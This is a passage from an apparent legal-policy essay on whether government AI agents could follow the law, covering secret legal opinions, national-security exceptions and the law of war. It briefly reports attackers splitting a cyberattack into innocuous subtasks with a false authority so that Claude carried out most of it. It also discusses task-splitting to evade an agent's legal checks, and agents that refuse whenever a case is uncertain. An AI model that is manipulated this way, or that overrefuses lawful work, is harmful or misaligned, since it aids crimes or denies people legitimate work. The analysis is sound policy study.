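Alternatively, the agent could predict what a court would decide. Holmes set out this prediction theory of law in the same lecture as his "bad man". He argued that a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or failing to do something. The theory appeals to O'Keefe and colleagues because it ties the agent to an existing human authority. But a crude prediction gives the wrong answer in the CIA case. An agent that predicted only the consequences would have gone ahead, because in 2002 no court was likely to convict an interrogator who followed the memos. The Justice Department later declined to prosecute those who had.

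O'Keefe and colleagues therefore bar the agent from assuming that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, hide evidence illegally, commit perjury or persuade the president to issue a pardon. These things might change the outcome of a case, but they have no bearing on whether the act is legal. They compare the agent to a federal judge who has to apply state law that the state's courts have not settled. The judge makes what lawyers call an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule, and it would plainly be wrong to base that guess on one of the justices taking bribes.

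The torture memos suggest two additions to the list. The agent should not count on prosecutors declining to bring charges, or on a defence that excuses the person but leaves the act illegal, such as reliance on official advice. It should ask whether a court that knew all the facts would hold that the act broke the law. The memos look weak by that test. Judges would have had no reason to defer to a reading that OLC itself could not sustain, and the claim that a president can override a criminal statute in wartime had little support even in the executive's own precedents.

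The answer is less certain for individual techniques. Price quotes Goldsmith's later remark that the legality of the CIA's original methods was "always a closer question than critics have publicly acknowledged", because Congress had left loopholes in the statute. The agent would then need a threshold for how likely an order must be to be illegal before it refuses. If it refuses whenever there is a one in ten chance of illegality, it will refuse many lawful orders, and if it waits for near certainty, it may carry out torture. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes act in doubt, but they do not say what the threshold should be.

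Predicting how a court would rule is hardest for rules that never reach one. Whether a president may begin a bombing campaign without Congress is largely a matter of executive practice, and there are few judgments to extrapolate from. An AI agent could still make a prediction, but nobody could check whether it was accurate.

The agent could instead rely on its own reading of the law. In the CIA case this would probably have worked, since a careful reader of the statute has good grounds to call waterboarding torture. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent's reasoning may lead it to very unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could destabilise the legal system. They add that the law may sometimes have no determinate answer. The history of the memos lends their worry some support. Margolis feared that Yoo's loyalty to his own convictions had led him to give extreme advice, so the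 trouble came from a lawyer who sincerely trusted his own reading. An AI agent with an equally confident theory of presidential power would have reached the same result, and every copy of it would have done so at once. Letting the agent rely on its own reading also gives whoever trains it considerable influence over the law.

These rules could also be combined, so that the agent checks more carefully when more is at stake. It would follow the agency's lawyers on how to calculate a filing deadline. If an order would kill, injure or imprison someone, the agent would need an official opinion that the order is lawful, and would also ask whether a court could reasonably accept that opinion. If not, it would refuse and refer the matter to a named human, such as a senior military lawyer.

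Price's standard for reliance could serve as the check. Under it, an opinion that resolves a genuine conflict between accepted kinds of legal argument, such as text, history and precedent, deserves respect even from a judge who would have decided the other way. If the agent had applied this test before the act instead of years afterwards, it would have rejected the general theory in the torture memos and refused to schedule the waterboarding.

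This is the most promising of the rules, but it depends on the agent recognising a serious case. The 2002 opinions defined severe pain so narrowly that the CIA's techniques fell outside the definition. An agent that relied on the opinions to judge seriousness would have found nothing to check. The agent would have to judge from the physical facts, such as a man strapped to a board who cannot breathe. A narrower and better-argued opinion might also have passed the test for some of the same techniques. And a referral within the ordinary chain would have gone to the lawyers who wrote the opinions, so who receives the referral matters as much as the test.

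### Could Congress require an agent to disagree with the president?

Under every rule except simple acceptance, an agent will sometimes refuse an order that the president considers lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute requiring such agents would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch, but they do not answer the question.

The argument that a law-following AI workforce would intrude on the president's power starts from the Constitution's grant of the executive power to the president. If the president must decide what the law means in order to carry it out, then a workforce that acts on a different reading takes part of that power away. A president can dismiss a stubborn lawyer and appoint another, but could not lawfully replace an agent whose disposition Congress had fixed. A long tradition, which scholars call departmentalism, also holds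 that each branch may interpret the Constitution for itself in doing its own work. Jefferson and Lincoln claimed the right to disregard judicial precedent altogether. Since the Second World War, presidents have mostly claimed independence only where the courts have left gaps.

OLC already has a broader argument available. In April 2026 it concluded that the Presidential Records Act, the post-Watergate law that makes a president's official papers public property, is entirely unconstitutional, and advised the White House that President Trump need no longer comply. In *A New Low?*, Shaub (2026), a former OLC lawyer, criticizes the opinion's principle that Congress may not pass a law that "burdens rather than facilitates the exercise of executive power". An agent that refuses orders burdens that power almost by definition. But Shaub points out that the Justice Department's lawyers could cite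 nothing for the principle except the OLC opinion itself, and that the Supreme Court rejected many of the same arguments in 1977, when former President Nixon made them.

The rule that presidents may not suspend laws supports the other side. English monarchs had claimed this power, and Price reads the duty to take care that the laws be faithfully executed as denying it to presidents. In 1838 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the duty "implies a power to forbid their execution". Requiring the government's AI agents to obey criminal statutes would hold the president to what the Constitution already demands. The president could still form an opinion about the law, publish it and instruct human officials to follow it. Congress would only be deciding what kind of machine public money may buy. Clarke and Epps's history also supports this side, because if OLC opinions bind by custom, Congress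 has more room to say what weight an AI agent must give them. But it does not refute the claim that the president's own reading binds by virtue of the office.

Shaub bases Congress's authority over presidential papers on its power to regulate public property. Its spending power is probably a firmer basis for regulating government AI, because agencies often rent access to AI models without owning them. But presidents have resisted spending conditions. In his first signing statement, in 2017, Trump asserted a right to disregard funding restrictions on matters including diplomacy, military detention and military command.

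The strength of the objection depends on which rule the statute imposes. Requiring agents to refuse orders that a court would clearly hold illegal takes little power from the president, since modern presidents accept in principle that courts have the last word in cases before them. Requiring agents to follow their own reading of the law on questions no court has decided, such as the limits of the president's war powers, would take much more power from the president and give it to a machine and its makers. A statute based on constrained prediction of court rulings is therefore easier to defend than one based on the agent's own judgement.

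Whichever rule Congress chose, the executive would rule on the objection first. If OLC declared the statute unconstitutional, agencies could start buying agents that had not passed the test. The records case shows that courts can respond quickly. Historians and watchdog groups sued within weeks, and by August they were defending on appeal an order against the White House's refusal to comply, according to *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) by American Oversight, one of the plaintiffs. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that at the appeal hearing in October the judges pressed the government's lawyer to name some limit on the president's authority over his papers. But in that case OLC had published its opinion and the plaintiffs were people who use the records, while a classified programme might have no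 published opinion and no such plaintiffs.

### One ruling, every agent

Giving courts the last word creates a different danger. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that a single district judge could change the interpretation of the law for all law-following agents. Today, rulings against human officials spread slowly because government lawyers read them narrowly, appeal them and argue about whom they cover. This frustrates the people who won, but it also limits the damage from a mistaken ruling. Software could apply a new reading everywhere within hours. Even if every judge acted in good faith, one judge's eccentric views would have a much wider effect, and judges would face more pressure because more would depend on their rulings.

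One proposal would send disputes about the law governing these agents to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. Congress already uses three-judge panels for certain election cases, on the ground that those cases need unusually broad public acceptance. A panel would make it much harder to pick a sympathetic judge. But it would be slower than a single judge, which matters if the agents are already acting on a wrong interpretation of the law, and it could not resolve questions that never reach a court.

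The agent's own rule for interpreting the law could also reduce the problem. One district judge's decision does not bind other judges, so an agent that predicts how the Supreme Court would rule should treat a surprising decision as modest evidence and wait for the appeal. It would still have to obey an injunction that covered its conduct.

The same speed would help the executive. If agents accept the government's reading of the law, one OLC opinion or one statement from the president could redirect all of them at once, without the trial, opposing lawyers or appeal that a court case allows. In 2002 the torture memos had to pass through many people before anyone acted on them, and each of those people could have objected.

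## What if the legal authority for an order is secret?

An AI agent can assess whether a court would accept the government's legal opinion only if it can read that opinion. Governments often rely on secret legal authority, meaning legal opinions, court rulings or directives that they do not publish. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to look up statutes and cases on the web, but a search will not find a secret opinion. That opinion may give a published statute a meaning that no ordinary reader would expect.

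### Where secret law comes from

OLC publishes only some of its opinions. In *Freedom of Information Act Request*, Daniela Nogueira (2019) of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked the office for every formal opinion it had written before February 1994. She cited an estimate that it had published "only a fraction" of its opinions, and called the rest "secret law" on subjects from torture to welfare benefits. Many of these opinions contain no military secrets, and the government withholds them as confidential legal advice.

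The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges, rules on requests to spy inside the United States. For decades it heard only the government's side and published almost nothing. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and officials have had to review its significant rulings for possible release.

Presidents also issue classified directives, which have the same legal force as public executive orders. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that, according to a classified OLC opinion, a president may depart from a published executive order without amending it. An agent that relies on the published order could therefore be wrong about the rules in force.

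Before the CIA carries out a covert action abroad, the president must sign a document called a finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, or in extraordinary circumstances to eight congressional leaders. In 1985 President Reagan signed a finding that approved, after the fact, the CIA's part in a shipment of missiles to Iran, and his national security adviser later destroyed it. Congress banned retroactive findings in 1991. Under the same statute, a finding cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or of any federal statute, so an agent could safely assume that a finding does not excuse a federal crime.

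The state secrets privilege keeps secret matters out of ordinary courts by letting the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, but it does not authorise any action. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1953, after three widows sued over a military plane crash and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. The families obtained it about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and, in their view, contained no secrets.

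### The phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for an order to hand over "any tangible things". A 2006 amendment required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. Most readers would have taken this to mean the records of a suspect, or of people connected with one.

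The government secretly argued that it could collect nearly everyone's phone records because it could find the few that mattered only by searching all of them, which made all of them relevant. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting the records since 2001 as part of Stellar Wind, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection under Section 215. Phone companies then gave the NSA daily records of which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said.

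The court allowed an analyst to search from a phone number only if there was a reasonable, documented suspicion linking it to terrorism. The analyst could then trace contacts up to three steps away. If each person has 75 contacts, three steps reach more than 420,000 people. In 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which only about 1,900 had met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

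Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, knew about the programme but could not describe it publicly. Wyden warned the Senate in 2011 that when Americans discovered how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The public found out in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the surveillance court's orders to the press. The court did not write a full opinion explaining why the statute allowed the collection until after the leak.

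The leaked order named a company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so the ACLU could show that the programme affected it and could sue. In December 2013 one federal judge held that the programme probably violated the Constitution, and another held that it was lawful. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised it, and called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government argued that Congress had endorsed its reading by renewing the statute in 2010 and 2011, but the judges answered that Congress could not have endorsed a programme that many members and the public knew nothing about. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and in 2020 a second appeals court also held that it had been illegal.

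By the end of 2013, fifteen judges of the surveillance court had approved the programme about 35 times. An AI agent that demanded proof of authority would have received a genuine court order and kept collecting. Seven years of secret approvals had not exposed the mistake, but open argument in an ordinary court did so within two years.

### The boat-strike opinion

The OLC opinion on the strikes against alleged drug boats is still secret. In the lawsuit over its release, Judge Engelmayer wrote that President Trump authorised military force on 25 July 2025 against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. He wrote that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered strikes on suspected drug vessels on 5 August, reportedly without requiring forces to identify anyone on board. By 1 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed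 at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

The public knows about the opinion from leaks and from members of Congress who have read it. The ACLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026) collects many of these accounts. Representative Jim Himes said the opinion is 48 or 49 pages long and rests on the claim that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels. That is a legal term for a war between a state and an organised armed group, in which soldiers may kill enemy fighters instead of arresting them. The ACLU replies that drug trafficking is a crime and that the cartels are not armed groups in this sense. According to The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming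 the Target Is Drugs* (2025), the government's lawyers treat the drugs, rather than the people on the boats, as the target. Senator Tim Kaine said the opinion misquotes documents from the founding era. Senator Eric Schmitt, who has also read it, called the strikes "completely authorized".

The Washington Post reported that, according to the opinion, personnel who take part in the strikes would not be exposed to future prosecution. Himes said that such a promise, together with the unanimous agreement of government lawyers, "feels sufficient to tick the box for military officers". The promise cannot bind a court, but the Justice Department's refusal to prosecute CIA interrogators who relied on the torture memos suggests it would influence prosecutors.

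Few people can check what the OLC opinion contains. *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Government's Motion* (Clayton and Aronoff, 2026) states that the executive branch has only four copies, all on paper. The Pentagon keeps its copy in a safe in its general counsel's office, and only a limited number of senior officials and their lawyers have read it. Yet General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told senators that commanders were "rigorously following that legal opinion". The government called his remark ambiguous and said that the military's orders are in separate documents. If he meant the OLC opinion, most of the people carrying out the strikes are following a document they have never seen.

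On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had adopted the opinion as its "working law", the rules it actually applies, and so could not withhold it as lawyers' advice. He left open whether it is protected as a confidential communication with the president, which depends on how widely it has been shared beyond the president's circle. He ordered the government to give him the opinion and a list of everyone who had seen it. The government gave him the opinion but objected to the list, and in October he called its arguments "baseless". The docket on the ACLU's case page, *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, shows filings up to 18 November but no release of the opinion. By then the lawsuit had produced one redacted chain of emails.

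The administration published its opinion on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, almost at once, which suggests that keeping the boat-strike opinion secret is at least partly a choice. Just Security pointed out that OLC set out the arguments in the Maduro opinion but left the president to decide whether the operation was constitutional.

### What the agent cannot know

Suppose an officer tells an AI agent that a classified opinion permits an order. The agent can't check this by searching public sources, because they wouldn't contain the opinion even if it were real. It has to rely on how often officers who make such claims are honest. In a well-run agency they nearly always are, so trusting them is reasonable. But law-following AI is meant for the rare case in which an official is abusing power, and that official would also claim that a secret opinion permits the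 order.

Giving an AI agent a security clearance would help only sometimes. An agency could let the agent read a classified opinion on an isolated computer and then erase the agent's memory of it, which is impossible with a human reader. But the boat-strike opinion is not stored even on classified networks, so an agent with the highest clearance would still need someone to open the safe where it is kept. An agency might also fear that a user could later trick the agent into revealing what it had read.

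Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns against official secrecy, wants Congress to make OLC publish an index of all its opinions, including the classified ones. An agent could then at least check that an opinion exists. A classified register could allow the same check for authorities whose titles are secret. Neither the index nor the register would show whether an opinion is sound or covers the act in question.

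An official can also avoid the agent's question by dividing an illegal plan into tasks that each look lawful. In the tax office, one agent could compile a list of donors to the opposition from public records, another could flag returns with large deductions, and a third could send audit letters to everyone on both lists. No single task would reveal that the purpose was to punish opponents. Similarly, an agent that tracks boats in the Caribbean does the same work whether the Coast Guard will board them or the military will destroy them.

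Hackers have already used this method. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers split the work into small technical jobs and gave Claude a false authority for them, saying that it was working for a security firm testing defences. Claude carried out most of the operation.

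Secret agencies divide work among their human staff too, so that a single spy can't betray a whole operation. But people talk to colleagues, read the news and remember past assignments, so they may eventually work out what the whole operation is, which an AI agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one cannot do. One remedy is a separate monitor that sees the logs of all the agents working for an office and looks for a pattern. That monitor would have to know every secret that the division of work was meant to protect, so agencies would have good reasons as well as bad ones to resist it.

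### The people cleared to check

Human officials who cannot read a secret legal authority rely on a few people who can. The closest are their agency's lawyers, but the White House can shut them out. Goldsmith later wrote that before he took over OLC in 2003, even the NSA's lawyers could not see the Justice Department's legal analysis of Stellar Wind. When he read it, he found serious flaws, which led to the confrontation of 2004.

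Inspectors general are officials inside each agency who investigate waste and illegality. Intelligence agency staff can report an urgent concern to their inspector general, who can pass it on to Congress. Inspectors general are more independent than the lawyers, but a president can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025. The law covers reports from employees and contractors. An AI agent is neither, so an inspector general has no clear duty to act on its complaint.

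Congress is the check furthest from the president's control, but members who learn a secret usually cannot discuss it in public, as Wyden and Udall found. In 2011 the Justice Department wrote a letter explaining the phone records programme for members to read before they voted on renewing Section 215, but the House intelligence committee did not share it with the rest of the House. Notification was much broader for the boat strikes. The White House said that it had held thirteen briefings and that every member of Congress could read the legal opinion. The strikes continued, and the death toll rose from at least 185 in late April 2026 to at least 249 by December.

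These safeguards work best when somebody wants to hide a legal authority that would not hold up if someone else reviewed it. They work much less well when the lawyers, the president and a majority in Congress all accept it. Himes made this point about the boat strikes. An officer who doubts an order can take it up the chain of command, but the chain, he said, "bumps pretty quickly into those who have issued the OLC opinion".

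### An analyst and a memo it may not see

Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI agent as an analyst. A supervisor tells it to search the private messages of 4,000 American citizens for contact with a foreign terrorist group. The supervisor says that a classified memo authorises the search but that the agent may not see it. The government normally needs a court order to read citizens' messages, and an official who deliberately spies without legal authorisation can go to prison. The search is therefore lawful only if the memo exists, is legally sound and covers this search.

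The analyst could trust the supervisor. If the memo is real and sound, nothing is lost, and the search may be over in minutes. If the supervisor invented it, the government has illegally read the messages of 4,000 people, who will probably never find out and so cannot sue. Any official who learned that the words "classified memo" were enough could also use them with every copy of the agent.

An AI agent could refuse to carry out a search that its supervisor says a secret memo authorizes. If the memo doesn't exist, refusing prevents the crime, or at least forces the supervisor to find a person to do the search, who could then be prosecuted. If the memo is real, refusing delays a lawful investigation and might let an attack go ahead. An agent that always refused such orders would be useless for much legitimate intelligence work, and the agency would probably replace it with a more obedient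 one.

Or the analyst could pause and demand confirmation from a cleared human who does not report to the supervisor, such as a lawyer in the general counsel's office. That person would read the memo and confirm, under their own name, that it is real, still in force and covers this search. If it is, the check delays the search by hours or perhaps days and adds some work for a few cleared staff. The delay could be shorter in a real emergency, because surveillance law already lets the attorney general approve urgent surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days. If the memo is invented, the supervisor has to deceive or recruit a second person, who could go to prison, and the request leaves a record for an inspector general to find.

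Demanding confirmation is clearly the best of the three options when the danger is a lying supervisor, and much weaker when the memo is real but wrong. A lawyer who confirmed only that the authority existed would have let the phone records programme continue, and could truthfully do the same for the boat strikes. The lawyer should therefore also have to say whether a court that knew all the facts could accept the memo's reasoning, as the agent would ask if it could read the memo itself. That question might have led an honest lawyer to stop Stellar Wind, as Goldsmith partly did. The phone records programme would have been harder to stop, because the lawyer could have pointed to a court that had already accepted the reasoning in secret.

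## How much law still binds an AI agent under national-security exceptions?

Governments also openly exempt defence and intelligence work from many rules. Some AI laws exclude military and intelligence systems, and some ordinary statutes give officials extra powers during a rebellion, a war or a declared emergency. Human rights treaties also let governments suspend some rights in a grave crisis. None of these exceptions permits murder or torture. An AI agent that follows the law has to apply the exceptions too, so it needs to know the limits of each one.

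### Exclusions from AI laws

The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also requires the makers of high-risk systems to test them, keep logs and let people oversee them. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* explains that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law already governs military activity.

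The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends a system to the police, the Act covers the police's use of it. But according to an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw, and other laws or a future court ruling could narrow the exception. The EU's highest court held in 2020 that governments can't escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when they make phone companies hand over customers' data. For now the exclusion makes less difference than it seems to. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many police systems, apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide by the compliance company Modulos.

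The Council of Europe, a non-EU human rights organisation of 46 states, has drafted the first binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty at all, so the treaty sets no such condition for them. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, and the EU had ratified the treaty the month before. The treaty takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). In June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*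 still listed no starting date for the EU.

The United States has no general AI statute, so its national-security exclusions are in executive policy, which a president can change alone. A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, tells civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before use and to give the people it affects a way to appeal. The memorandum excludes national security systems, meaning the computers used for intelligence, military command and weapons. President Biden issued separate rules for those systems in 2024, including a ban on using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights.

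On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days. The policy is to match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate" and include a classified annex, so part of it will be secret. The memorandum does require the government to use AI consistently with the Constitution and privacy law, and it forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, dismisses this language as lip service. The group has a point, since the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. But the Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind the agencies whether or not the memorandum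 mentions them.

An exemption from an AI law removes only the duties in that law, so an exempt act can still be unlawful. If a European security service used an AI agent to score citizens for loyalty and locked up the lowest scorers, the AI Act's ban on social scoring might not apply, but the detentions would still violate the European Convention on Human Rights and almost certainly the country's own constitution.

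The exclusions, however, remove the requirements for testing, logs and human oversight, which are how anyone would find out whether an agent obeys the rest of the law. The security service must still not detain people arbitrarily, but no AI law requires it to check that its agent won't. A future law requiring government AI agents to follow the law would have the same gap if its drafters copied the usual exclusion, because it would not cover the armies and intelligence services for which O'Keefe and colleagues think the requirement matters most.

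### Emergency powers in ordinary law

Emergency statutes add powers rather than exempting a whole field from the law. In the United States, a president who declares a national emergency can use well over a hundred powers that Congress wrote into other statutes, each with its own limits. In February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, even though it lets a president regulate imports during an emergency.

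The Insurrection Act is the exception most likely to put soldiers and the AI agents assisting them among civilians. Using the army for police work is a federal crime unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The Act gives that authorization when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or when the president considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must first order the crowd to disperse. Troops may then enforce the law, but the Act doesn't suspend the Constitution or the criminal code, so a soldier who shoots a peaceful protester commits the same crime as a police officer who does so.

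Surveillance law has similar exceptions. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can approve surveillance without a court order for up to fifteen days after Congress declares war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised military force but did not declare war. The Bush administration later argued that this authorisation had implicitly permitted Stellar Wind, a warrantless surveillance programme that ran for years. An AI agent that looked up the exception would have found a clear limit and an official argument that it did not apply.

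The agent's main difficulty is that these powers often depend on facts that the president determines. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone judges whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Courts have been more willing to examine what the government may do after declaring an emergency. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued, because the government had not identified any authority for the military to enforce the law there.

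An AI agent could divide the question in the same way. It has poor grounds for overruling a president's finding that a rebellion exists, which would be a political judgement. But it can take the finding as given and check whether the statute permits the particular act. That check would allow an order to help troops guard a courthouse but not an order to hold protesters indefinitely without charge. The agent would not catch a president who invents a rebellion to put troops on the streets, so courts and Congress would have to deal with that.

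### Suspending rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most countries have joined, lets a government suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in an emergency. Article 4 requires an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and the government must notify the other parties to the treaty. The measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or breach the country's other international obligations.

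Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments can never suspend the right to life or the bans on torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive criminal punishment. They must also continue to recognise everyone as a person before the law and to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The right to life is not absolute, since the treaty forbids only "arbitrary" killing. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that in wartime the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary.

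After the 2001 attacks, Britain derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory, because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. But the judges could not strike down an act of Parliament, so the detentions stayed lawful under domestic law until Parliament replaced the statute in 2005. An AI agent managing the prison would have had to choose between a valid statute and the treaty that the statute violated, and the definition of law-following AI does not settle that choice.

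When the United States joined the Covenant in 1992, the Senate consented with a declaration that courts could not apply the treaty's rights directly, so the treaty has little force in the country without a statute. The Constitution allows only one suspension of this kind. In a rebellion or invasion, the government may suspend habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner asks a court to review a detention. Scholars disagree about whether suspension makes a detention lawful or only stops a court from hearing the complaint. If suspension only closes the court, it works like the immunities that leave an act illegal, and a law-following agent should still refuse to carry out an illegal detention.

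### What remains, and why war changes it

Much law remains after all these exceptions. The Constitution still limits searches, punishments and detention. Federal statutes punish murder, torture committed abroad and war crimes, and military law punishes soldiers for murder and cruelty. Under the United Nations Convention against Torture, no "exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war, can justify torture. Since 2015, a statute has limited most US interrogators to the techniques in an Army manual, which does not include waterboarding. An agent that received the CIA's 2002 request today would have a much clearer rule to apply than the disputed definition of severe pain.

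This list has mattered more since January 2026, when the Pentagon began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). If suppliers cannot set their own limits, only the law restricts what the agent does.

The ban on murder is harder to apply than the ban on torture, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters in an armed conflict. A government that can't exempt itself from the law of murder can still claim to be at war, and the dispute over the drug-boat strikes is largely about this claim. If there is no armed conflict with the cartels, deliberately killing the crews is murder, however precise the weapons are. An AI agent asked to help with such a strike would need to settle whether a conflict exists before applying any rules about targets.

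### Why the law of war is hard to apply

The law of war permits killing but also restricts it. Some of its rules are fairly easy to state as limits on an agent. Soldiers may not kill prisoners, attack people who are surrendering or declare that they will take no survivors. Other rules require judgement about facts. For example, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that states often regard this category as "undefined and largely undefinable". A civilian driving ammunition to soldiers who are firing it probably qualifies, while one driving it from a factory to a port probably does not, and the two trucks may look the same from a drone.

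Proportionality is harder still. The rule forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how many civilians actually died.

Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition store in the basement of a block of flats. An AI agent could use drone footage to estimate how many residents are at home at each hour, and then model the blast. It might predict twelve civilian deaths at midnight and three at noon. It would then have to estimate the military advantage. The store may supply a brigade that will attack next week, but the brigade may have other stores, and the attack may not come. These predictions are uncertain, though an agent with good data might make them better than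 a tired officer.

The two estimates have no common unit, so better data would not complete the assessment. No treaty specifies how many civilian lives a week's delay to an enemy attack is worth, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite the view that "no abstract calculations" are possible. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the same way. Courts have also decided few proportionality cases, so an agent that predicts how a judge would rule has little to learn from. If engineers trained it on past strikes instead, it would learn what one army had been willing to do.

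Armies have handled this partly by deciding who must approve a strike. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later said that a strike expected to kill thirty or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. This threshold made a senior person responsible for the judgement but did not determine whether the strike was lawful. An AI agent could easily apply a threshold like that.

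An agent could also help attackers meet their legal duty to take feasible precautions. In the example, it could point out that waiting until noon would probably save nine lives and ask whether the delay mattered. Refusing whenever the balance was uncertain would be a poor substitute and would not always be safer. Participants at the Cambridge workshop on law-following AI discussed the danger that an overcautious weapon might fail to engage a lawful target and leave the soldiers relying on it exposed.

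### Rules for using weapons and rules for designing them

Law-following AI regulates how an agent is built, whereas the law of war mostly regulates what armed forces do with their weapons. The workshop's main example was nuclear weapons. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice judged their legality mainly by the circumstances of their use, despite their destructive power. The law does ban some weapons because of their nature, including biological weapons, which can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and poisoned weapons, which cause needless suffering.

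States must also review new weapons before using them. A software update can change an AI system's behaviour, so a review may be out of date within months. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) starts from the premise that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can.

O'Keefe and colleagues give a reason to regulate the design of AI agents more than the design of most weapons. A commander can decide not to fire a missile near a school, but can't correct software that mistakes school buses for troop carriers in low sun, and may not know about the fault. Every copy of the software would make the same mistake, and an enemy might learn to provoke it. They conclude that design rules fit the law of war best where rules on use can't ensure compliance, and that highly autonomous agents plausibly meet that condition. An army could still argue that close supervision is enough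 for a particular system.

In November 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It commits governments to use military AI in accordance with the law of war and to take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure they do. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), though China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and it places the duty on states, which could meet it by relying on careful officers, even if the AI could not refuse orders.

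### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rules on the design of autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must decide that using the weapon would comply with the law of war, but nobody has to control it by hand.

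Testers must check that an autonomous weapon works in realistic conditions and keeps to limits of time and place "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't keep to those limits, it must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals for urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

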